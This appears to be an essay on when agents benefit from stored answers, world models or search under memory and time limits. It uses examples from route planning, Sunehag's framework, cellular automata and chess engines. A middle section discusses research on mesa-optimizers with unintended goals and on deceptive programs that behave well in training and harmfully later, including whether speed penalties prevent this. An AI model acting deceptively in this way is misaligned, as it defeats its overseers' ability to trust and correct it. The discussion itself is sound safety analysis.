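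This imposes a condition on memory. Suppose that two histories end with the same observation, but a result has a probability of 80% after one and 20% after the other. An agent whose memory does not distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both. However it bets, its chance of winning, averaged over the two histories, is 50%, which is 37.5% below the best possible chance of 80%. An agent that does better must remember something that distinguishes the histories.

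An agent offered even odds will bet on a result whether its probability is 60% or 90%, so the choice doesn't reveal the exact probability. Nayebi proves that even a perfect agent's choices may leave the probabilities undetermined. To recover them, the experimenter has to offer the same bet against a series of lotteries with different chances of winning, and see where the agent switches between them. With ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05.

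A table with a separate row for every history would also pass these tests. Nayebi stresses that an agent only has to make the distinctions that affect its test results, so different tasks select for different internal structure.

An agent may therefore need only part of a model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) proves that agents which can carry out a range of intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, covering the states and actions relevant to those intentions. In tabletop robotics tasks, partial models left fewer options to search and led to higher rewards than full ones. The city agent could likewise omit any district that none of its routes would cross.

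### When compression leads to a model

*What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* gives an informal argument for the step. Suppose training fills an agent's memory with good responses to situations that are as different from one another as possible. In a new situation, the agent finds the most similar stored ones and combines their responses. This works if similar situations call for similar actions and the stored examples are close enough together. In a sufficiently varied environment, the stored examples will be too far apart, and the agent comes under pressure to infer the state of the world and work out a response from that.

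The argument is plausible, but it covers only two alternatives to a plain table, which are combining stored answers and modelling the world. The left-hand rule, which is to keep following the wall on the left, does neither, and it works even in loop-free mazes unlike any in the agent's training.

A stricter argument applies when the policy gives the shortest route to every destination. A short search program can compute this policy from the city map, and another short program can recover the map from the policy by determining whether each street is open. The shortest descriptions of the policy and the map can therefore differ in length by only about the size of these programs. A policy compressed to near its minimum length must contain the information in the map and little else.

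This argument requires a very tight cap, because a looser one leaves room for forms between a lookup table and a map. The compressed routing table for Los Angeles, for example, handled every destination without being a street map. In the city of 10,000 junctions, a one-megabyte cap is 400 times the size of the map, which is plenty of room for such forms. Some neural networks even give good directions when their internal map is incoherent.

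The step from a compressed policy to a world model also depends on how regular the world is. If the world has no regularity, as under the uniform prior, a model may be larger than the table. A very regular world, such as a city where every street is open, allows a simple rule that is shorter than any map. The step is most convincing for a city with scattered closures, where the streets have a compact description but the correct turns follow no simpler pattern.

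Another objection goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model". An agent that can look around after every move has less need to store predictions. The wall-follower, for example, discovers each closure on arrival. But an agent can see only the streets at its present junction, and to stay on a shortest route it must choose one before it can see whether the way is blocked ten junctions later. The objection is therefore much stronger when mistakes do little harm than when the agent has to be right the first time.

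A policy that must contain the map's information still might not search it. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* expresses hesitation about inferring search from the need for a world model, because an agent might get from the state of the world to the right action more like a calculator does. The Los Angeles program works roughly this way, finding directions by arithmetic without exploring routes.

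## How a limit on time alone favours stored answers

If storage and preparation time are unlimited and only the time per decision is limited, a lookup table is very hard to outperform. Every agent has to take in the situation and give an action, and between these two steps a table only has to fetch one entry.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, notes in the comments on Marc Carauleanu's *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (2021) that looking up an m-bit answer to an n-bit question takes at least n + m operations on any reasonable low-level model of a computer. In the city of 10,000 junctions, 27 bits identify the trip and 2 bits give the direction, so a lookup takes at least 29 operations. A search has to read and write the same bits, so it needs at least 29 operations plus any it performs in between.

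A program can beat this minimum only by reading less. If every street is open, for example, the machine that compares coordinates can usually stop after a few binary digits. Christiano treats this as a question of how fast the table can be. A designer could arrange the stored answers as a tree of questions about single digits, so that the agent stops as soon as only one answer remains.

### What a stored bit saves

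Sunehag's framework quantifies how much time stored information saves. The least work, w(λ), is the smallest amount of computation a system needs to reach a required result when it receives at most λ bits of help. Conversely, the work-bounded complexity, K(w), is the fewest bits of help the system needs to reach that result within w units of work.

Sunehag's example resembles a combination lock. The system receives a program that accepts exactly one string of n bits, and it tests candidate strings in numerical order until the program accepts one. A hint consists of the first λ bits of the right string. In the worst case, the right string is the last one the system tests, so

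w(λ) = 2^(n − λ) for λ ≤ n, and K(w) = n − ⌊log₂ w⌋ for 1 ≤ w ≤ 2^n.

With n = 20 and no hint, the system needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tests. Each bit of the hint halves that number. A budget of 1,024 tests requires a 10-bit hint, and a budget of one test requires all 20 bits.

The hint only saves work, since the accepting program already determines the right string and the system could work it out without help. Sunehag calls such information work-reducing information if the system has kept it from earlier instead of receiving it with the task. More precisely, it is a difference in what the system has stored that lowers the minimum work needed when everything else stays the same.

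Suppose an agent has to open any of a million locks on demand, each with its own 20-bit code. Storing every code in a lookup table takes 2.5 megabytes and lets the agent open each lock with one test. Storing only the first half of each code takes 1.25 megabytes, but the agent may then need up to 1,024 tests per lock. If only time is limited, the agent has no reason to store less than the full codes.

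These figures apply to one search procedure, and Sunehag notes that a different method may be faster. For instance, if the accepting program only compares its input with a stored string, the agent could read the code from the program without testing anything.

A similar exchange rate holds much more generally. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider tasks for which a checker can verify any proposed solution, such as proving a theorem with a proof checker. A solver could eventually succeed by trying everything, so past experience cannot make it more accurate, only faster. They prove that the greatest possible speed-up from training on data D satisfies

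log speed-up = I(h : D),

where h is the solution and I(h : D) is the algorithmic mutual information, roughly the number of bits that the data save in describing the solution. With logarithms to base 2, ten shared bits allow a speed-up of about a thousand.

Conversely, a solver that achieves a given speed-up must have learned at least the corresponding number of bits, while one with unlimited time need not learn anything. A time limit therefore creates a need for stored information, but the theorem does not require that information to be a list of answers.

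### What preparation costs

Preparation is never really free, so the designer has to consider how often the agent will use the result. Sunehag compares the costs over a series of tasks. In a simple case, a stored resource takes C units of work to build and κ units per task to maintain, and saves Δ units on each task. Over H tasks, it pays for itself if

H(Δ − κ) > C.

Building the city's table takes about 10⁸ junction visits, and each lookup saves up to 10,000. If the table needs no maintenance, it saves as many visits as it took to build after about 10,000 worst-case queries. It takes more queries if most destinations are nearby, because a search would then visit fewer junctions and each lookup saves less.

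The agent could also fill in the table as it goes. The first time someone asks for a destination, it runs the search to the end and stores the right move from every junction. This takes up to 10,000 visits, after which every trip to that destination needs only a lookup. The total never exceeds 10⁸ visits, and the agent does no work for destinations that nobody requests. But the first trip to each destination is as slow as before, so this approach fails if every decision has a strict time limit. The designer then has to compute the moves for every possible trip in advance, including trips that never happen.

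The number of queries the full table needs to make up for its preparation time depends on the method it is compared with. For Western Europe, preparation would take six days. With enough memory to hold the table, it would make up for that time after roughly 240,000 queries, compared with plain search. Bast and colleagues also measured contraction hierarchies, a method that adds shortcuts past unimportant junctions and then searches the resulting network. Preparing the shortcuts took 5 minutes, and a query took 110 microseconds. The data took up no more memory than for plain search, to the nearest tenth of a gibibyte. Compared with plain search, this method makes up for its preparation time after about 140 queries. The full table would need almost 5 billion queries to make up for its preparation time compared with contraction hierarchies.

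Maintenance matters just as much when the world keeps changing. If the designer rebuilds the city's table after every closure, the table saves time only if there are more than 10,000 worst-case queries between closures. On real roads, travel times change with traffic, so a table that takes six days to build would be out of date before it was finished. Customizable Route Planning, one of the methods in the survey, therefore separates the preparation that depends only on the road layout from the part that depends on travel times. Repeating the second part for Western Europe took about 0.37 seconds on 12 processor cores, and queries took under 2 milliseconds.

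### Where the stored answers come from

Whoever builds the table also has to know the right answers. The agent with the city's table has no map, but the table works only because its builder had a map to search. In this case, the time limit means that the builder, rather than the agent, has the world model.

A builder without a map could let a vehicle learn by trial and error, using the real streets in place of the model. If the vehicle learned each entry separately, at one minute per entry, 10⁸ entries would take about 190 years. The builder could also copy the answers of an experienced driver, but the driver must have gained the knowledge somehow.

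Sunehag defines "acquisition depth" as, roughly, the least work that can produce a capable system from short instructions. It can be very high even if the finished system needs hardly any work to run, as with the tables of results for chess endgames. So a world model may have been necessary to produce an agent that acts by lookup, even though the agent need not consult one when it decides.

### Large tables are slow

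The argument for tables also assumes that fetching an entry takes the same time however large the table is. Computer scientists often assume this, but it cannot hold for arbitrarily large memories. *Memory access is O(N^[1/3])* (2025) argues that access time grows with the cube root of the memory's size. A memory twice as long, wide and high holds eight times as much, but takes twice as long to access because signals must travel twice as far and cannot exceed the speed of light.

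A situation described by n bits can take 2^n forms, so every three extra bits make a full table eight times larger and, by the cube-root rule, double its access time. Lookup time therefore grows exponentially with the length of the description. Even with unlimited storage, a method whose running time grows more slowly will be faster than the table once descriptions are long enough.

For small tables the effect is negligible. The limit set by the speed of light is also very generous. ACCU's *Hard Upper Limit on Memory Latency* calculates that a memory of 2¹⁰⁰ bytes, or about 10³⁰, could not guarantee access in less than 25 nanoseconds. Real memories are much less dense than the calculation allows, so their signals must travel further.

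The table for Western Europe may already be too large to be the fastest option. In the measurements of Bast and colleagues, the method closest to it in speed is hub labels. Each junction stores a list of its distances to selected junctions, called hubs, which are chosen so that any two junctions share a hub on a shortest route between them. To find the distance between two junctions, the program compares their lists. The fastest version took 0.25 microseconds per query and used 17.7 gibibytes of memory.

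The full table's query time of 0.06 microseconds is for the test machine's memory, but the table would be about 68,000 times larger than the hub labels. If 0.06 microseconds is typical of a memory just large enough to hold the labels, the cube-root rule gives about 2.5 microseconds for one large enough to hold the table. By this rough estimate, the full table is ten times slower than a method that still does some calculation.

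### A shortcut that stores no cases

A simple formula is the strongest counterexample to the claim that time limits favour tables. Sunehag considers a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At each step, every cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and keeps the remainder after division by two, so 1 + 1 gives 0. This system is called rule 102, and it is a cellular automaton, which means that all its cells follow the same local rule. The task is to find the value of one cell after T steps, where T is a power of two.

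A direct simulation computes T cells for the first step, T − 1 for the second, and so on, for a total of T(T + 1)/2. For T = 1,024, that is 524,800 updates.

Now write a(i, t) for the value of cell i after t steps. After two steps,

a(i, 2) = a(i, 0) + a(i + 1, 0) + a(i + 1, 0) + a(i + 2, 0) = a(i, 0) + a(i + 2, 0).

The middle cell appears twice and cancels out. Two steps therefore have the same form as one step, except that the second cell is two places away. Applying the same argument to pairs of double steps gives a formula for four steps, then eight, and for any power of two:

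a(i, T) = a(i, 0) + a(i + T, 0).

Sunehag counts work on a machine that reads a tape one cell at a time and must pass over 1,025 cells to get from one end to the other. A machine that can go straight to any cell needs to read only two, which reduces the work from the order of T² to the order of T.

A full lookup table for this task would have an entry for each of the 2¹⁰²⁵ possible starting rows, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. Even if such a table could exist, an agent that read the whole starting row to find its entry would take longer than one that used the formula, which fits on one line, stores no cases and requires reading only two cells.

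Other horizons are not much harder. For example, a horizon of 1,000 steps splits into jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8, so the program needs six passes over the row.

Someone first had to discover the formula and show that it was correct. Sunehag points out that checking its answers by direct simulation would again take work of order T². An agent that checked every answer this way would gain nothing from the formula. The saving depends on a proof like the one above, which covers every case at once.

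Finding a formula like this by blind search can take an extremely long time. Achille and Soatto explain a classic result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff, which shows that a universal solver can complete any task of this checkable kind in at most 2^ℓ(A) times as long as a specialised program A takes, where ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. For a program of only 100 bits, that factor is about 10³⁰. An agent that already has the program avoids the search, so 100 stored bits can save an enormous amount of time even though they contain no answers.

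Some fast programs rely on stored cases. The Hashlife algorithm, which simulates the cellular automaton Conway's Game of Life, stores blocks of cells with their later states and reuses those states whenever the same block appears. It works well if patterns repeat, but it still needs the rules of the game to calculate each block's later states the first time.

A time limit therefore favours work done in advance, which may produce a better algorithm instead of a table. The best choice depends on whether the problem has a shortcut and whether anyone has found it.

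### Do time penalties discourage learned search?

For AI systems, training does the preparation. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues ask when training will produce a program that itself searches for good actions, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Such a program could be dangerous because the goal of its search might differ from the one its trainers intended.

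"Risks from Learned Optimization" hypothesises that penalising description length favours mesa-optimizers, which are trained programs that themselves run a search, and that penalising running time disfavours them. A search program is a highly compressed version of the policy it produces. Even if the training environment contains only one long maze, a program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn. A penalty on running time instead favours working out useful rules during training, which leaves less for the trained program to compute.

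This assumes that the training process can afford the preparation. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model. An environment has N different kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. The training process has a total of P units of optimisation to spend, measured in bits. Building a program that can do x units of its own optimisation costs f(x), and the rest of the budget is spread over the N situations. The total applied to each situation is

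(P − f(x))/N + x.

If f(x) = cx for a constant c, this equals P/N + x(1 − c/N), so more search at run time helps exactly when N is greater than c. For example, if each unit of search requires 100 units of training, search helps when there are more than 100 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on questionable simplifications, but it shows why a time penalty might fail to prevent learned search in a varied environment.

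Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty a "double-edged sword" because it might give any mesa-optimizers that still arise simpler goals that are quick to evaluate. They compare this to evolution, where a child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts, not because it has worked out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. Pain is in effect a stored answer about what matters. Such answers save time, but they can lead to bad decisions when circumstances change.

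Hubinger and colleagues also offered a "speculative conjecture" that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit (a network of logic gates without loops) that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. But Hubinger then argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit might contain a learning algorithm. Some researchers had hoped that a time penalty would prevent deception, where a program behaves well during training and harmfully later, because a deceptive program has to spend time checking whether training is over.

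Hubinger's argument uses tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples". If there are enough such tasks, the fastest way to solve them may be to run a learning algorithm on the examples. A minimal circuit would then contain that algorithm. But the circuit's speed doesn't guarantee that the models it learns will be fast, so they might be deceptive. Hubinger expects a lookup table to need less computation than learning when there are few tasks, but more when there are many.

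One commenter found it strange that the fastest program would learn a policy when it could contain the policy from the start. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write the direct program, not because learning is faster. Hubinger replied that a table would be too large for some sets of tasks. For example, it is hard to do better than following the slope downhill when looking for the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table would fail for infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest program to consist of good rules that solve the problem directly. Rule 102 supports the commenter's intuition, but it is only one, very regular case.

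Another commenter noticed that Hubinger's proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches or learns. The proof shows that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive. It is still unknown whether such a set exists, so the conclusion depends on how plausible the example of learning from images is.

Part of the disagreement comes from different ways of measuring time. In a comment on Carauleanu's essay, Christiano points out that a circuit cannot memorise a large table and then use only part of it. Every gate counts towards the circuit's size, whether or not it affects the present answer. For the city, suppose that no shortest route is longer than 200 moves. A circuit can then search by marking neighbouring junctions in 200 rounds, with a separate copy of all 10,000 junctions for each round. The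 comparison with a plain table, wired as a tree of switches, looks like this:

| What counts as time | Full table | Map and search |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on an ordinary computer | one lookup | up to 10,000 junction visits |
| Depth of the circuit | 27 switches | 200 rounds |
| Size of the circuit | about 2 × 10⁸ switches | about 2 × 10⁶ junction updates |

Each junction update takes several gates, but the search circuit is still likely to be smaller than the plain table. The table is much shallower, so a penalty on depth encourages large tables even though a penalty on circuit size discourages them.

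Carauleanu uses another measure, the speed prior, which combines running time with description length. A table's length grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while Carauleanu expects a learning algorithm's to grow much more slowly. As tasks are added, the speed prior might therefore come to favour learning. But Carauleanu adds that a compressed table might undo this advantage, and that a time penalty during training might also make the learned models fast, which would restore some of the hoped-for safety. In the arguments based on circuit size and the speed prior, a table loses because its storage counts against it, so they are not arguments about a limit on time alone.

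The review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* notes that researchers have mostly studied speed penalties for general models of computation, such as Turing machines and circuits, and that it is unclear how directly these results apply to neural networks.

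## Both limits at once, with chess as the measured case

Suppose the agent's program in the city of 10,000 junctions can take up at most one megabyte and visit at most 100 junctions per decision. Neither the full table nor a full search fits within these limits, but the program can store part of the table and do a limited search. One megabyte can hold the map, a short search program and the stored moves towards almost 400 destinations. For other destinations, the program can search every junction within six streets, because there are at most 85 of them, even where no streets are closed.

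If all trips are equally common, the stored moves cover 4% of them and the short search about 1% more. For the rest, the program can compare coordinates and head roughly toward the destination. This takes hardly any space or time, and it is often correct if few streets are closed. The combined program does better than the table, search or rule could alone under the same limits.

There is probably a better way to use the megabyte, though. On the road network of Western Europe, contraction hierarchies, which store shortcuts, made queries about 20,000 times faster than plain search while using hardly any more memory. A similar method might handle many more of the city's trips.

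### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define what "best possible" means when computing is limited. For a machine M, the best program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), where l ranges over all programs that M can run.

E is the set of environments the agent may face, each with its probability. V is the expected value of everything that happens when M runs the program l in those environments. An agent that runs l_opt is bounded-optimal.

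The definition needs no separate penalty for slow computing, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. For example, a chess program could search every line to the end of the game and then play the best move. Russell and Subramanian call this calculative rationality, since the program eventually returns the choice that was right when it began. But it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time under tournament rules.

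The storage limit restricts which programs are available. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results against a given group of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian don't identify it. The definition sets a standard but gives no method for meeting it, and the best program could be a table, a search or any combination of the two.

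They can find the best program in a much simpler setting. The agent has a set of decision procedures, each with a fixed running time and a known quality, and runs some of them in a fixed order. When time runs out, it acts on the best result so far. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. If each second instead reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program again runs a single procedure, the one whose quality minus that total reduction is highest.

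When the deadline is uncertain, running two procedures in sequence can be better than running either alone. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A quick procedure takes one second and gives a result of quality 0.5, while a slow one takes five seconds and gives a result of quality 0.9. The quick one has a 90% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.45. The slow one has a 50% chance, so its expected value is also 0.45. If the agent runs the quick procedure and then the slow one, it has the quick result from one second to six seconds and the slow one's result after that. The expected value is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61.

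Russell and Subramanian tested such sequences on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. The program could choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

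If the designer doesn't know how the deadlines are distributed, the program can run the best procedure for one unit of time, then the best for two units, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this program's result at every moment is at least as good as that of a program designed for the true distribution.

These results show that a fast, rough answer can be worth having even if the agent also has a slow, accurate method. A small table is one way to provide such an answer. The results are not very informative about storage, because they assume that the machine can hold every procedure in the sequences, and each procedure is a black box that may itself contain a table.

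### Popular trips and closed streets

The balance between storing and computing also depends on which questions people ask. Suppose that 1% of the city's trips make up 90% of requests. Storing these million trips takes 3.6 megabytes, with a 27-bit key to identify each trip and 2 bits for its direction. The program looks up every request and searches the map only when it finds no entry. One request in ten then takes up to 10,000 junction visits, so the average falls to about 1,000. A full table would eliminate these searches but take seven times as much space.

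The program needs the keys to recognise a trip that it has not stored, which a perfect hash function cannot do. If the popular trips all lead to the same 100 destinations, the program can instead use the starting junction's number as an address. The entries then need no keys and take only 250 kilobytes, which fits under the one-megabyte cap.

Since every keyed entry has the same size, the program saves the most searching by storing the trips with the highest product of frequency and search length. A very common trip to the next corner may not be worth storing, because a search finds the route almost immediately.

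Uneven demand helps much more with a limit on average time than with a strict deadline, because the unpopular trips are as slow as before. A 100-visit cap on every decision would still rule out most of them.

When the world changes, a map is easier to update than a full table. Suppose a river divides the city into two halves of 5,000 junctions, and two bridges each carry half of the 50 million possible trips between them. If one bridge closes, the map changes by one bit, but 25 million trips need a new route, and many entries in the table now direct the agent to the closed bridge.

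The table of 100 popular destinations takes much less work to rebuild after a closure than the full table. Rebuilding it takes a million visits and each request then saves 9,000 visits on average, so it makes up for the rebuilding after about 110 requests, compared with 10,000 for the full table. This advantage depends on how the popular trips are distributed. If they lead to all 10,000 destinations, the program may have to run nearly as many searches as for the full table, even though it stores only 1% of the entries.

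A program with both a table and a map can also delete the affected entries and search for the answers until it has time to replace them, whereas a program with only the table has no other way to get those answers.

### Splitting memory between a model and a plan

Tamborski and Abel (2025), in *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how an agent should divide a fixed memory between a world model and a plan. Their agent had 500 units of memory. Each unit could store either one transition, which records what an action did in some state, or one node of a search tree, which forms part of the plan. The stored transitions make up the world model, and the plan contains results computed from it.

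The agent moved through a small grid with four goals. More distant goals gave larger rewards, from 0.2 to 0.8, but each step subtracted 0.01, so the best possible return was 0.65. Before acting, the agent saw a stream of recorded transitions once and kept a random selection. It then planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly simulates possible futures and explores the promising ones further. Tamborski and Abel tried different splits and averaged the returns over 20 runs.

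The agent couldn't plan as far as any goal when it had too little memory for the plan, and its returns were near zero. When it had too little for the model, it forgot the transitions it needed for planning. Returns therefore followed an inverted U, peaking when each had about 250 units. The curves' asymmetry suggests the plan may need somewhat more memory than the model.

The even split is unlikely to be a general rule. When the recordings contained only direct routes to the goals, a wide range of splits did about equally well. When they contained only random movement, the agent got the lowest possible return however it divided its memory. The agent also chose its memories at random, computed its plan only once and could not collect more data. An agent that could recognise useful transitions would presumably need less space for its model.

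In another experiment, Tamborski and Abel divided a small neural network between knowledge that stays useful and knowledge about the current task. The agent collected objects on an endless grid, where the rewards for two kinds of object swapped every 150,000 steps. It earned about 0.2 per step with an even split and 0.3 with only 10% given to lasting knowledge. With a larger network and memory, it earned about 0.3 whatever the split, so how an agent divides its memory seems to matter only when memory is scarce.

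### Chess endgame tables

Chess has been measured at a much larger scale. Its rules are an exact world model that takes up very little space, but searching with it to the end of the game is impossible from most positions. The rules never change, so a stored result stays correct.

An endgame table, or tablebase, contains the result of every position with a few pieces left, counting kings and pawns. A program builds it backwards from checkmate, marking the positions from which a player can force a known win, then the positions that lead to those, and so on. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the smaller tables first. Promoting a pawn leads to a different set of pieces, which also needs its own table.

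The largest complete set covers seven pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (revoof, 2018), the announcement on the chess site Lichess, gives the set's size as 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. Two machines, one with 384 processor threads and over a terabyte of working memory, took five months to build it. The compressed tables use about 0.35 bits per position. Recording one of three equally likely results would take about 1.6 bits, so the format must exploit a great deal of regularity.

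In these tables, one file records whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss, but no file stores moves. To choose a move, a program uses the rules to generate the position after each legal move and looks up those positions. So even a player that relies entirely on the tables needs a world model to look one move ahead.

The results alone are not always enough to win. A program could keep moving between won positions without making progress until 50 moves have passed without a capture or pawn move, when the rules allow a draw. A separate file therefore records how far each position is from the next winning capture, pawn move or checkmate.

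Adding one piece makes the tables roughly a hundred times larger. In *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain?*, Infu lists 939 mebibytes for five pieces, 149.2 gibibytes for six and 16.7 tebibytes for seven. Ronald de Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), expects the eight-piece tables to take between 1.5 and 2 petabytes. De Man wrote the program that generated the seven-piece tables and has now written one that can build eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware.

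One of de Man's first two tables covers four knights against two rooks and took 5 hours and 40 minutes to build. Its many identical pieces make it 48 times smaller than some others. The largest tables without pawns might take 12.5 days each on the same computer, and the largest with one pawn about a month. The complete set has 2,520 tables, but people could build many of them in parallel. De Man says the real problem is "who wants to host 2 PB of data".

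In February 2026, Lichess released a partial set that avoids most of this burden. It covers eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until there is a capture, and a capture leads to the seven-piece tables, so the set can be built without first building the pawnless eight-piece tables. Lichess's *Op1* (2026) gives the set's size as 63 tebibytes for about 5 × 10¹⁴ positions.

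This is a real case of uneven demand. The set contains 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but covers about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. Lichess explains that a game starts with eight such pairs of pawns and that at least one often survives. The partial set takes about 4% of the space that de Man expects for the full one, although the two use different formats. Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

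Looking up a position in this set takes more than one memory access. The server guesses which side is winning, calculates the position's index, searches a list in memory to find the right block, reads the block from disk and decompresses part of it. If the guess is wrong or the position is a draw, the server needs another lookup from the other side's point of view. It does all this in parallel for the position after each legal move.

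Even so, these lookups replace calculations that no engine could perform during a game. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) mentions a position from the new set in which one side can force a win in 584 moves if the 50-move rule doesn't apply.

### How engines combine tables, networks and search

The strongest chess programs combine all of these methods. Stockfish, a free engine in development since 2008, searches possible sequences of moves and skips branches that cannot affect its choice. It cannot search to the end of most games, so it stops partway and a small neural network estimates who is winning. The network condenses earlier calculation into its parameters. Chessify's *stockfish 18 available for online analysis* reports that version 18's network was trained on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

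Stockfish can run without endgame tables, but if it has them, it consults them whenever its search reaches a position they cover. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the engine's documentation, explains that when the current position is in the tables, the engine first discards any move that would worsen the result, then searches the remaining moves instead of playing one immediately.

All this stored material is what Sunehag calls work-reducing information, but one kind can replace another. Elo ratings make this measurable. If draws count as half a win, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91%. *Useful data*, also from Stockfish's documentation, reports that six-piece tables added about 15 points to the ratings of versions 6 to 8. The engine began using a neural network for evaluation in version 12, and by version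 15 the tables added only 2.7 points.

Jouni Uski's later *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* reports 50,000 games between two copies of Stockfish 17.1, one with the six-piece tables and one without. The copy without them was 1.26 points weaker, with a margin of error of 1.46, so about 149 gibibytes of perfect answers made no clear difference. The games were very fast, with 10 seconds per player plus a tenth of a second per move, and Uski expects an even smaller gain in longer games.

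This is probably because the engine now wins or draws most of these endings by itself, so the table seldom changes its move. The tables are still useful to someone who wants certainty about a position, since search and a neural network give only an estimate.

Search can use a lot of time if it is available. The release announcement *Stockfish 18* reports that the engine examines more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware. Even on old or cheap computers, though, it is stronger than any human. *Stockfish 19* reports a further gain of up to 44 points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings from the Computer Chess Rating Lists of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. These ratings come from games between engines and are not comparable with human ratings.

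### A transformer that plays without search

A designer can try to avoid search by doing all of the calculation during training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The resulting 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken one engine 8,864 days, or about 24 years.

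They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. Given a position and a move, a network estimates the probability of winning after that move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without exploring the opponent's replies. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one decision takes about 30 forward passes.

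The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign lost games while programs play on, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely.

The network must have learned more than the positions in its training data, but its size does not prove this. Its parameters take up about 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes each. A table of Stockfish's preferred moves for all 530 million training positions would take up roughly 430 megabytes, at about 5 bits per move plus 1.44 bits per position for a perfect hash function. The whole table would fit in the network, so the length argument cannot rule out that the network stores it.

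New positions are better evidence. Ruoss and colleagues tested the network on 10,000 chess puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. The network solved 95.4% of them, which a table of the training positions could not have done, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

The version of Stockfish that produced the training data, which had 50 milliseconds per legal move, solved 99.8%. In a tournament between the programs, it was rated 2711 and the network 2299. By the usual rating formula, the network would score about 9% against it. When Stockfish had 1.5 seconds per position, about the same total time, and could divide it freely among the moves, its rating was 2935.

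Some of the network's failures occurred because its input was the current position without the earlier moves. It could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which gives a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a check that treats any move causing such a draw as having a 50% chance of winning, but the program still could not plan to avoid being forced into one.

The program also sometimes failed to finish a won game. In training, every forced checkmate counted as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took. When several moves tied for the highest estimate, the program could switch between winning plans without completing any. In one game, a 9-million-parameter version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to checkmate in five. Endgame tables that record only wins, draws and losses have the same problem, so they need the separate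 file of distances.

To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish rated all five as almost certain wins. The program that played on Lichess therefore relied on Stockfish's search to finish some of its games, but not to reach the winning positions.

Depth mattered as well as size. With a fixed number of parameters, small networks solved 54.7% of a set of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. More layers allow more steps of calculation in sequence, but the benefit ended at around 16. It is unclear why four layers did worse than two.

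In the later *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team adapted the transformer's design to the chessboard. Their networks played better than networks of about the same size by Ruoss and colleagues, and needed fewer operations. In one test position, a version with 240 million parameters found the only move that saved the game and correctly evaluated the position as a draw.

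*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) repeats the approach with the newer Stockfish 17 as the teacher. The goal is a network that can suggest a move in any position, including positions unlike those in its training data.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a 15-layer network from the Leela project. BT4 outputs its preferences over all the moves at once, so it needs one forward pass per decision instead of about 30. The paper describes BT4's play as grandmaster level and reports that BT4 won all five games against a person rated above 2100. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because many players below that level could do the same. It is also unclear how well "without search" describes such a network, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside an earlier Leela model.

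### What each design spends

The three main designs have very different costs:

| | Storage | Work per move | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-piece tables | 18.4 TB | one or more lookups for each legal move | five months on two machines |
| Stockfish 18 | fits on low-end computers | as many positions as time allows, over 500 million per second on the fastest hardware | training on over 100 billion positions |
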